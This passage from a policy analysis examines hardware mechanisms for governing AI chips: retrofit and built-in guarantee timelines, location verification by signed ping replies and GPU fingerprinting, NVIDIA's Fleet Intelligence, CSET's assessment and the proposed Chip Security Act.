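The retrofit estimate ends at deployment, while the 3.7 to 7.9 years for new chips run until old chips have lost their importance, so these figures do not show that retrofits take half as long. If both are measured to deployment, the ranges overlap almost completely. A retrofit's advantage is that it can cover chips already in use, but Petrie and Aarne do not estimate how long fitting millions of them would take.

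The one-year figure also looks optimistic. Petrie and Aarne call their range a rough estimate and mention sources that estimate three years for major changes to an NVIDIA design. With three years instead of one, the total is 5.7 to 6.9 years, and a project that began in January 2027 would finish between late 2032 and late 2033.

The second part of the estimate relies on growth in computing power. Petrie and Aarne cite the research institute Epoch AI, which found that the installed computing power of NVIDIA chips was doubling every 10 months. If every new chip had a guarantee from a certain date and nobody retired an old one, the older chips' share of the total would fall to about 11% after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9. In Epoch's data, the shift to NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which arrived in the second quarter of 2020, fits this pattern well. Chips older than Ampere made up 11% of NVIDIA's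 installed computing power at the start of 2023 and 4% a year later.

More recent figures barely change the result. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of newly sold AI chips, from all major makers, was doubling every nine months. If total computing power grows at the same rate, the older chips' share would be about 8% after 2.7 years and 3% after 3.9. Epoch found some signs of a slowdown, though they were not statistically significant. With a large slowdown, to a doubling every 18 months, older chips would still make up 29% of the total after 2.7 years and 16% after 3.9.

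A chip generation's share of installed computing power can fall quickly. Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, made up 77% of NVIDIA's total at the end of 2024. A year later, according to the think tank IFP, Hopper had just over half as much computing power as its successor, Blackwell, or about a third of the two generations combined. Epoch finds that total AI computing capacity has since grown 2.6-fold in a year. If NVIDIA's total grew at that rate, Hopper's share would now be about 13%, plus any share added by its 2026 sales.

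Hopper chips remain useful even as their share falls. IFP also found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used Hopper chips, and that earlier generations had stayed in frontier training for about four years. The first Hopper chips appear in Epoch's data at the start of 2023, so their time in frontier training may be nearly over. A hardware retrofit begun in January 2027 would reach data centres in 2029 at the earliest, too late to govern much frontier training on H100s. Designing the retrofit for Blackwell and Rubin would make more sense.

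Existing chips' share of computing power also falls only because the total grows. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s. That is about 1,250 times the number Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model. These chips will gradually stop mattering if a rule covers only the most powerful models of the day, but if it sets a fixed limit, such as 10²⁵ FLOP, people could use them to break it for as long as the chips keep working.

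### Is the 2027 goal still realistic?

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. Companies were planning huge data centres for 2025 to 2030, and AI development after 2030 might still take place in them.

As of December 2026, a built-in design cannot meet that goal. NVIDIA has already started shipping Rubin, so the guarantee would have to go into a later chip, and even one year of work starting in January 2027 would end in 2028. A full retrofit would also be late. In April 2026, Ansari still rated flexHEG devices as having no working prototype. Offline licensing through firmware might be possible in 2027 if NVIDIA cooperated. Seals and cameras could also be ready that year.

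O'Gara and colleagues held a workshop on these mechanisms in August 2024 and came to a similar view. They consider major changes to chip designs less promising because these could take several years to reach production, and they call retrofits "especially valuable". Their view is not fully independent, since Petrie is a co-author. They also point out that nobody has tested existing methods of tamper protection extensively on AI chips, which is a problem for both routes. Chip makers therefore have no proven secure enclosure to add.

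Delay matters a lot because production is growing so fast. If total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the chips sold in one year have 1.5 times the computing power of all earlier chips combined.

### What happens to the chips left over?

Even if every new chip carried a guarantee, a treaty would have to deal with the old ones. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on manufacturers' records and government registers. Owners would register their chips, and inspectors would visit at random to check that owners still had them and had not assembled them into a powerful undeclared cluster. States could then recall and retrofit some of the chips. Aarne and Petrie don't say how many, and they would probably exempt consumer graphics cards.

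The census looks feasible because ownership is concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The remaining 29% is equivalent to almost 6 million H100s, spread among many more owners. Aarne and Petrie concede it would be very hard to prove that no government has a secret data centre, especially as a government might press companies to falsify their records. A census would therefore work better for domestic regulation than between rival governments, which would also need intelligence agencies to look for hidden chips.

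### Would early retrofits speed up a new design or delay it?

Petrie and colleagues expect the first systems to be improvised, combining confidential computing with a custom network interface card and protected by locks, seals, cameras and simple sensors. Governments might then require them in some settings, such as data centres abroad that hold sensitive models. If major powers later wanted an agreement, they could rely on these systems while experts from each side reviewed the design. The experts' findings would go into a new, internationally approved version.

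Early retrofits could speed this up by showing how often enclosures raise false alarms and which attacks work. Much of the engineering would also carry over. Petrie and Aarne expect that designers could later move the processor design and software developed for a NIC to other parts of the accelerator.

Retrofits could also cause delay. A chip maker reluctant to redesign its products could argue that the retrofit is good enough, and a government that has paid to install one may not want to pay again. The greater risk is probably waiting for the retrofit results before starting on the new chip. If design work began only after retrofits had reached data centres, the two estimates would add up to 5.7 to 11.9 years. Starting in January 2027, older chips would then stop mattering at the frontier between late 2032 and late 2038, instead of between late 2030 and late 2034. Retrofits are more likely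 to help if chip makers begin the built-in design at the same time and use early results from the retrofits to revise it.

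## What do chip makers, governments and researchers say is feasible now?

One modest guarantee, location verification, is already spreading to installed chips. It shows roughly where a chip is, usually from the time its signed replies take to reach known servers. Its main use is against smugglers and the resellers who supply them, because the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought China AI chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

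### How a signed reply limits a chip's distance

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published an early account of location verification, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, in 2024.

1. A trusted server at a known site sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which identifies the chip.
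4. The server works out how far a signal could have travelled in that time. Half of this is the chip's maximum distance.
5. Other servers repeat the check, and the chip must lie within range of them all.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so if a signal's round trip between a server and a chip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away, but it could be in Malaysia or much of Indonesia. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, in case the owner has a faster link than ordinary fibre. That raises the limit to 1,500 km, which still rules out mainland China.

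The distance limit calculated from a chip's reply time is usually much larger than the true distance, because cables don't run straight, routers add delay and the chip needs time to sign its reply. If a chip in Singapore took 25 milliseconds to answer a server in the same city, the fibre limit would be 2,500 km, which includes part of southern China. The check could not then rule out China, even though the chip had never left Singapore. Owners can add delay but not remove it, so they can only make a chip look further away. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is not in China, while a slow one is only a reason to investigate. GPS would be more precise, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that its signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

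All this assumes that the right chip answered. A smuggler could leave a decoy in Singapore that forwards each challenge to the real chip in China, but the delay would reveal that the chip had moved. If the smuggler had copied the chip's private key, the decoy could sign the reply itself and the server could not detect the switch, so the key must never leave the chip. A well-equipped laboratory might be able to extract the key from an H100. However, each chip has its own key, so someone smuggling 5,000 chips would have to extract 5,000 keys.

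The method suits retrofitting because it needs little from the chip. IAPS concluded in 2024 that a software-only version seemed feasible and relatively cheap. Transformer cites research suggesting that rolling out the necessary firmware update might cost less than $1 million. Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that engineers have also demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s.

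### Could a chip's irregularities replace its key?

One way around stolen keys is to identify each chip by tiny manufacturing differences, which nobody can copy as a file. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tested this on 24 NVIDIA H200s rented through a cloud service. Happel works at TamperSec, the enclosure company.

Their program makes the chip's main computing units race to read and increase a shared counter. The order in which the units reach the counter varies from chip to chip, and over many rounds it forms a fingerprint. A number called a seed sets which threads take part and how long each waits, so a different seed gives a different fingerprint. The verifier would record each chip's fingerprints for many seeds before sale. To check a chip later, it would send one of those seeds that it had not yet used, so that the owner could not replay an old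 answer.

Tee and Happel ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. They used eight of every ten runs as the record and tried to match the other two to the right chip. Single runs were matched correctly 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%. Every chip in the test was already on record, so the results don't show how often the method would accept a chip that wasn't. They also don't show whether fingerprints survive transport, ageing or changes in temperature.

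Timing may be the harder problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and Tee and Happel warn that an owner who made the program run faster could use the time saved to hide that the chip had been moved. A 1% speed-up would save 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel an extra 2,900 km each way. Tee and Happel suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that an attacker could not prepare for all of them. The method needs no new hardware, but the fingerprints of chips already sold were not recorded, and whoever recorded them now would have to be sure which chip was answering.

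### What has NVIDIA agreed to?

In August 2025, NVIDIA publicly opposed building controls into its chips, with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." (quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*). The slogan did not rule out location checks, which only verify where a chip is, whereas a kill switch is a form of enforcement.

In December 2025, NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Reuters reported that it would come first to Blackwell chips, which have stronger attestation than the older Hopper and Ampere generations, and that NVIDIA was studying options for those older chips. NVIDIA confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

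MIT Technology Review asked NVIDIA about smuggling again in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), NVIDIA avoided a direct answer, saying that governments and media had found "insignificant diversion", a tiny amount compared with the computing power China already had. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, in which the documented smuggling cases alone come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of what China had obtained by legal purchase or domestic production.

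NVIDIA has since made the tool compulsory for some customers. It began in Southeast Asia, where cloud providers had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence of all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Customers use the tool to prove the identity and location of their chips during audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. NVIDIA will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that called the overhaul a shift from NVIDIA's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

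Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs at the time. Even if each were worth three H100s, 100,000 GPUs would be only 1.5% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that all makers had sold by the end of 2025. NVIDIA's announcement does not name the GPU generations covered, so it is unclear whether the tool can now locate an H100. The demonstrations on H100s suggest that the basic method is not the obstacle.

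The new rule should make it harder for a neocloud to buy chips openly and pass them on, because the neocloud would have to account for the missing chips. The rule will do less to stop a smuggler who buys through a front company and never installs the software.

### Is a legal requirement feasible?

The chip industry and its critics disagree about whether lawmakers could require such checks everywhere. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that he remembered NVIDIA's representatives saying privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

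This account comes only from Foster, who said that NVIDIA had put nothing in writing. NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Both statements could also be true. NVIDIA may be able to make its own chips answer a server, while an industry-wide requirement would also cover companies with different chips and less control over where resellers send them. NVIDIA's decision eighteen days later to require its own tool weakens any claim that location checks are infeasible in general, but "untested" is still a fair description of a system covering millions of chips.

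Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale because chips sit inside servers, often several layers deep in somebody else's infrastructure. This objection seems weaker against occasional signed replies, which a chip can send from inside any server with a network connection. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an alternative in which neighbouring systems regularly check that the others are still there, so the owner would have to move the whole group to avoid detection. The article also suggests that no single method will suit every chip.

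### CSET's assessment

The most detailed recent study is *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Tracking AI Chips* considers five groups of methods and judges each method by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks (the signed-reply method) met all four criteria.

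| Method | CSET's judgement |
|---|---|
| Physical inspections | Qualify, and are useful for following up leads |
| Mail-in inspections | Not secure enough |
| Video inspections | Not secure enough |
| Inventory management tools | Not secure enough |
| Geolocation by GPS or network layout | Not secure enough |
| Geolocation by ping | Qualifies, and is the most cost-effective |

Some of the rejected methods also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. Feldgoise told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that the team had compared the costs of the two remaining methods, inspections and pings, in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. Pings also scale better as the number of chips grows, because an inspector has to visit each site.

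CSET describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial", while Transformer puts it at under $1 million. The two estimates may be compatible, because Transformer's covers only a firmware update. A working system also needs servers in many places, records of where each chip should be, and staff to investigate chips that fail verification.

The benefits are limited too. Feldgoise expects location checks to generate leads for BIS and to make smugglers spend money on evading them, but thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling this would deter. CSET warns that the method has significant shortcomings that reduce its net value and have received too little attention. A chip cannot reply to a check if it is switched off in a warehouse or if its new owner has disconnected it from the internet. A missing reply therefore has to count as a warning sign, and honest owners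 with broken equipment will trigger the same warning.

CSET advises regulators to let each company choose its own method at first. After a testing period, BIS could require the best one or leave the choice open. But CSET would centralise responsibility for knowing where each chip should be, because a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. To avoid conflicts of interest, it also recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the servers. Fleet Intelligence does not obviously meet that standard, since NVIDIA supplies the tool and customers use it to vouch for their own chips.

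### What would the Chip Security Act require?

The Chip Security Act would give this flexible approach a legal deadline. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The revised version, dated March 2026 and quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the Commerce Department would decide which kinds to accept. Ping-based checks and periodic visits by auditors would both qualify. Rehman objects that periodic visits need not be random, and that owners who know when auditors are coming can prepare.

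| Requirement | Deadline in the March 2026 version | If enacted in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A basic mechanism for covered chips | 1 year after enactment | December 2027 |
| A rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 1 year after enactment | December 2027 |
| A study of stronger mechanisms | 2 years after enactment | December 2028 |
| Stronger mechanisms, if Commerce wants them | 2 years after the study | December 2030 |

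The original bill allowed 180 days for the basic mechanism and one year for the study, and it required Commerce to mandate any stronger mechanisms the department found appropriate. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June also sets a one-year deadline for the basic mechanism.

The duty would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it to a new user within a foreign country. It would not apply to a chip that is already abroad and stays with its owner. If the owner resold it after the deadline, the chip would need a mechanism, even if it was an H100 made in 2023. Chips that stay in the United States would not need one.

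These terms favour retrofits at first. The basic mechanism has to use techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law, and one year is too short to design a new chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, an IAPS report co-authored by Avellar, likewise lists methods that policymakers could put in place in about a year. The later stage allows up to four years in total, which might be long enough for chip makers to build stronger mechanisms into new products.

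The Act would not require chips to enforce rules themselves. The Center for AI Safety points out that a clause prevents the Act from being read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop the chip from working outside an approved area. Foster wants to go further and plans a bill in 2027 that would require an advanced GPU to have a valid licence to operate, with a check before the chip could connect. That would be closer to the firmware licences that Petrie proposed, and it would conflict directly with NVIDIA's objection to kill switches.

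The Chip Security Act had not become law by early December 2026. Its supporters hope to attach it to the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress almost always passes. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence act by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). Two other bills are candidates for the same package, though neither is mainly about mechanisms in chips. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say over sales of advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act concerns exports of chip-making equipment. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The R Street Institute complains in *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* that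 using the defence act has cut short debate on the Chip Security Act.

### China's objections

In July 2026, after US lawmakers moved to put the three measures into the defence act, the Chinese government denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A year earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip the company made for the Chinese market.

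Unlike export controls, a treaty would need China's consent. China would have little reason to trust location servers run by an organisation that an American agency had certified, so the two governments would probably need servers that both could inspect.

### What a location check leaves unproved

A chip can pass every location check while its owner trains a model far above an agreed limit on training FLOP. The check needs only a key and a clock, and it doesn't provide the records of computation needed to verify such a limit.

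A chip's location does not show who is using it. Tech Policy Press notes that a GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company's customers in the region or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The US government has tried to address this with rules on remote access to chips, which NVIDIA says it is applying worldwide. Those rules depend on cloud companies knowing who their customers are, and a location ping cannot confirm that they do.

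Location data could still help with the census of chips that a treaty would require. Rehman notes that the Chip Security Act would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. With such a record, inspectors would know how many chips to expect in a foreign data centre.
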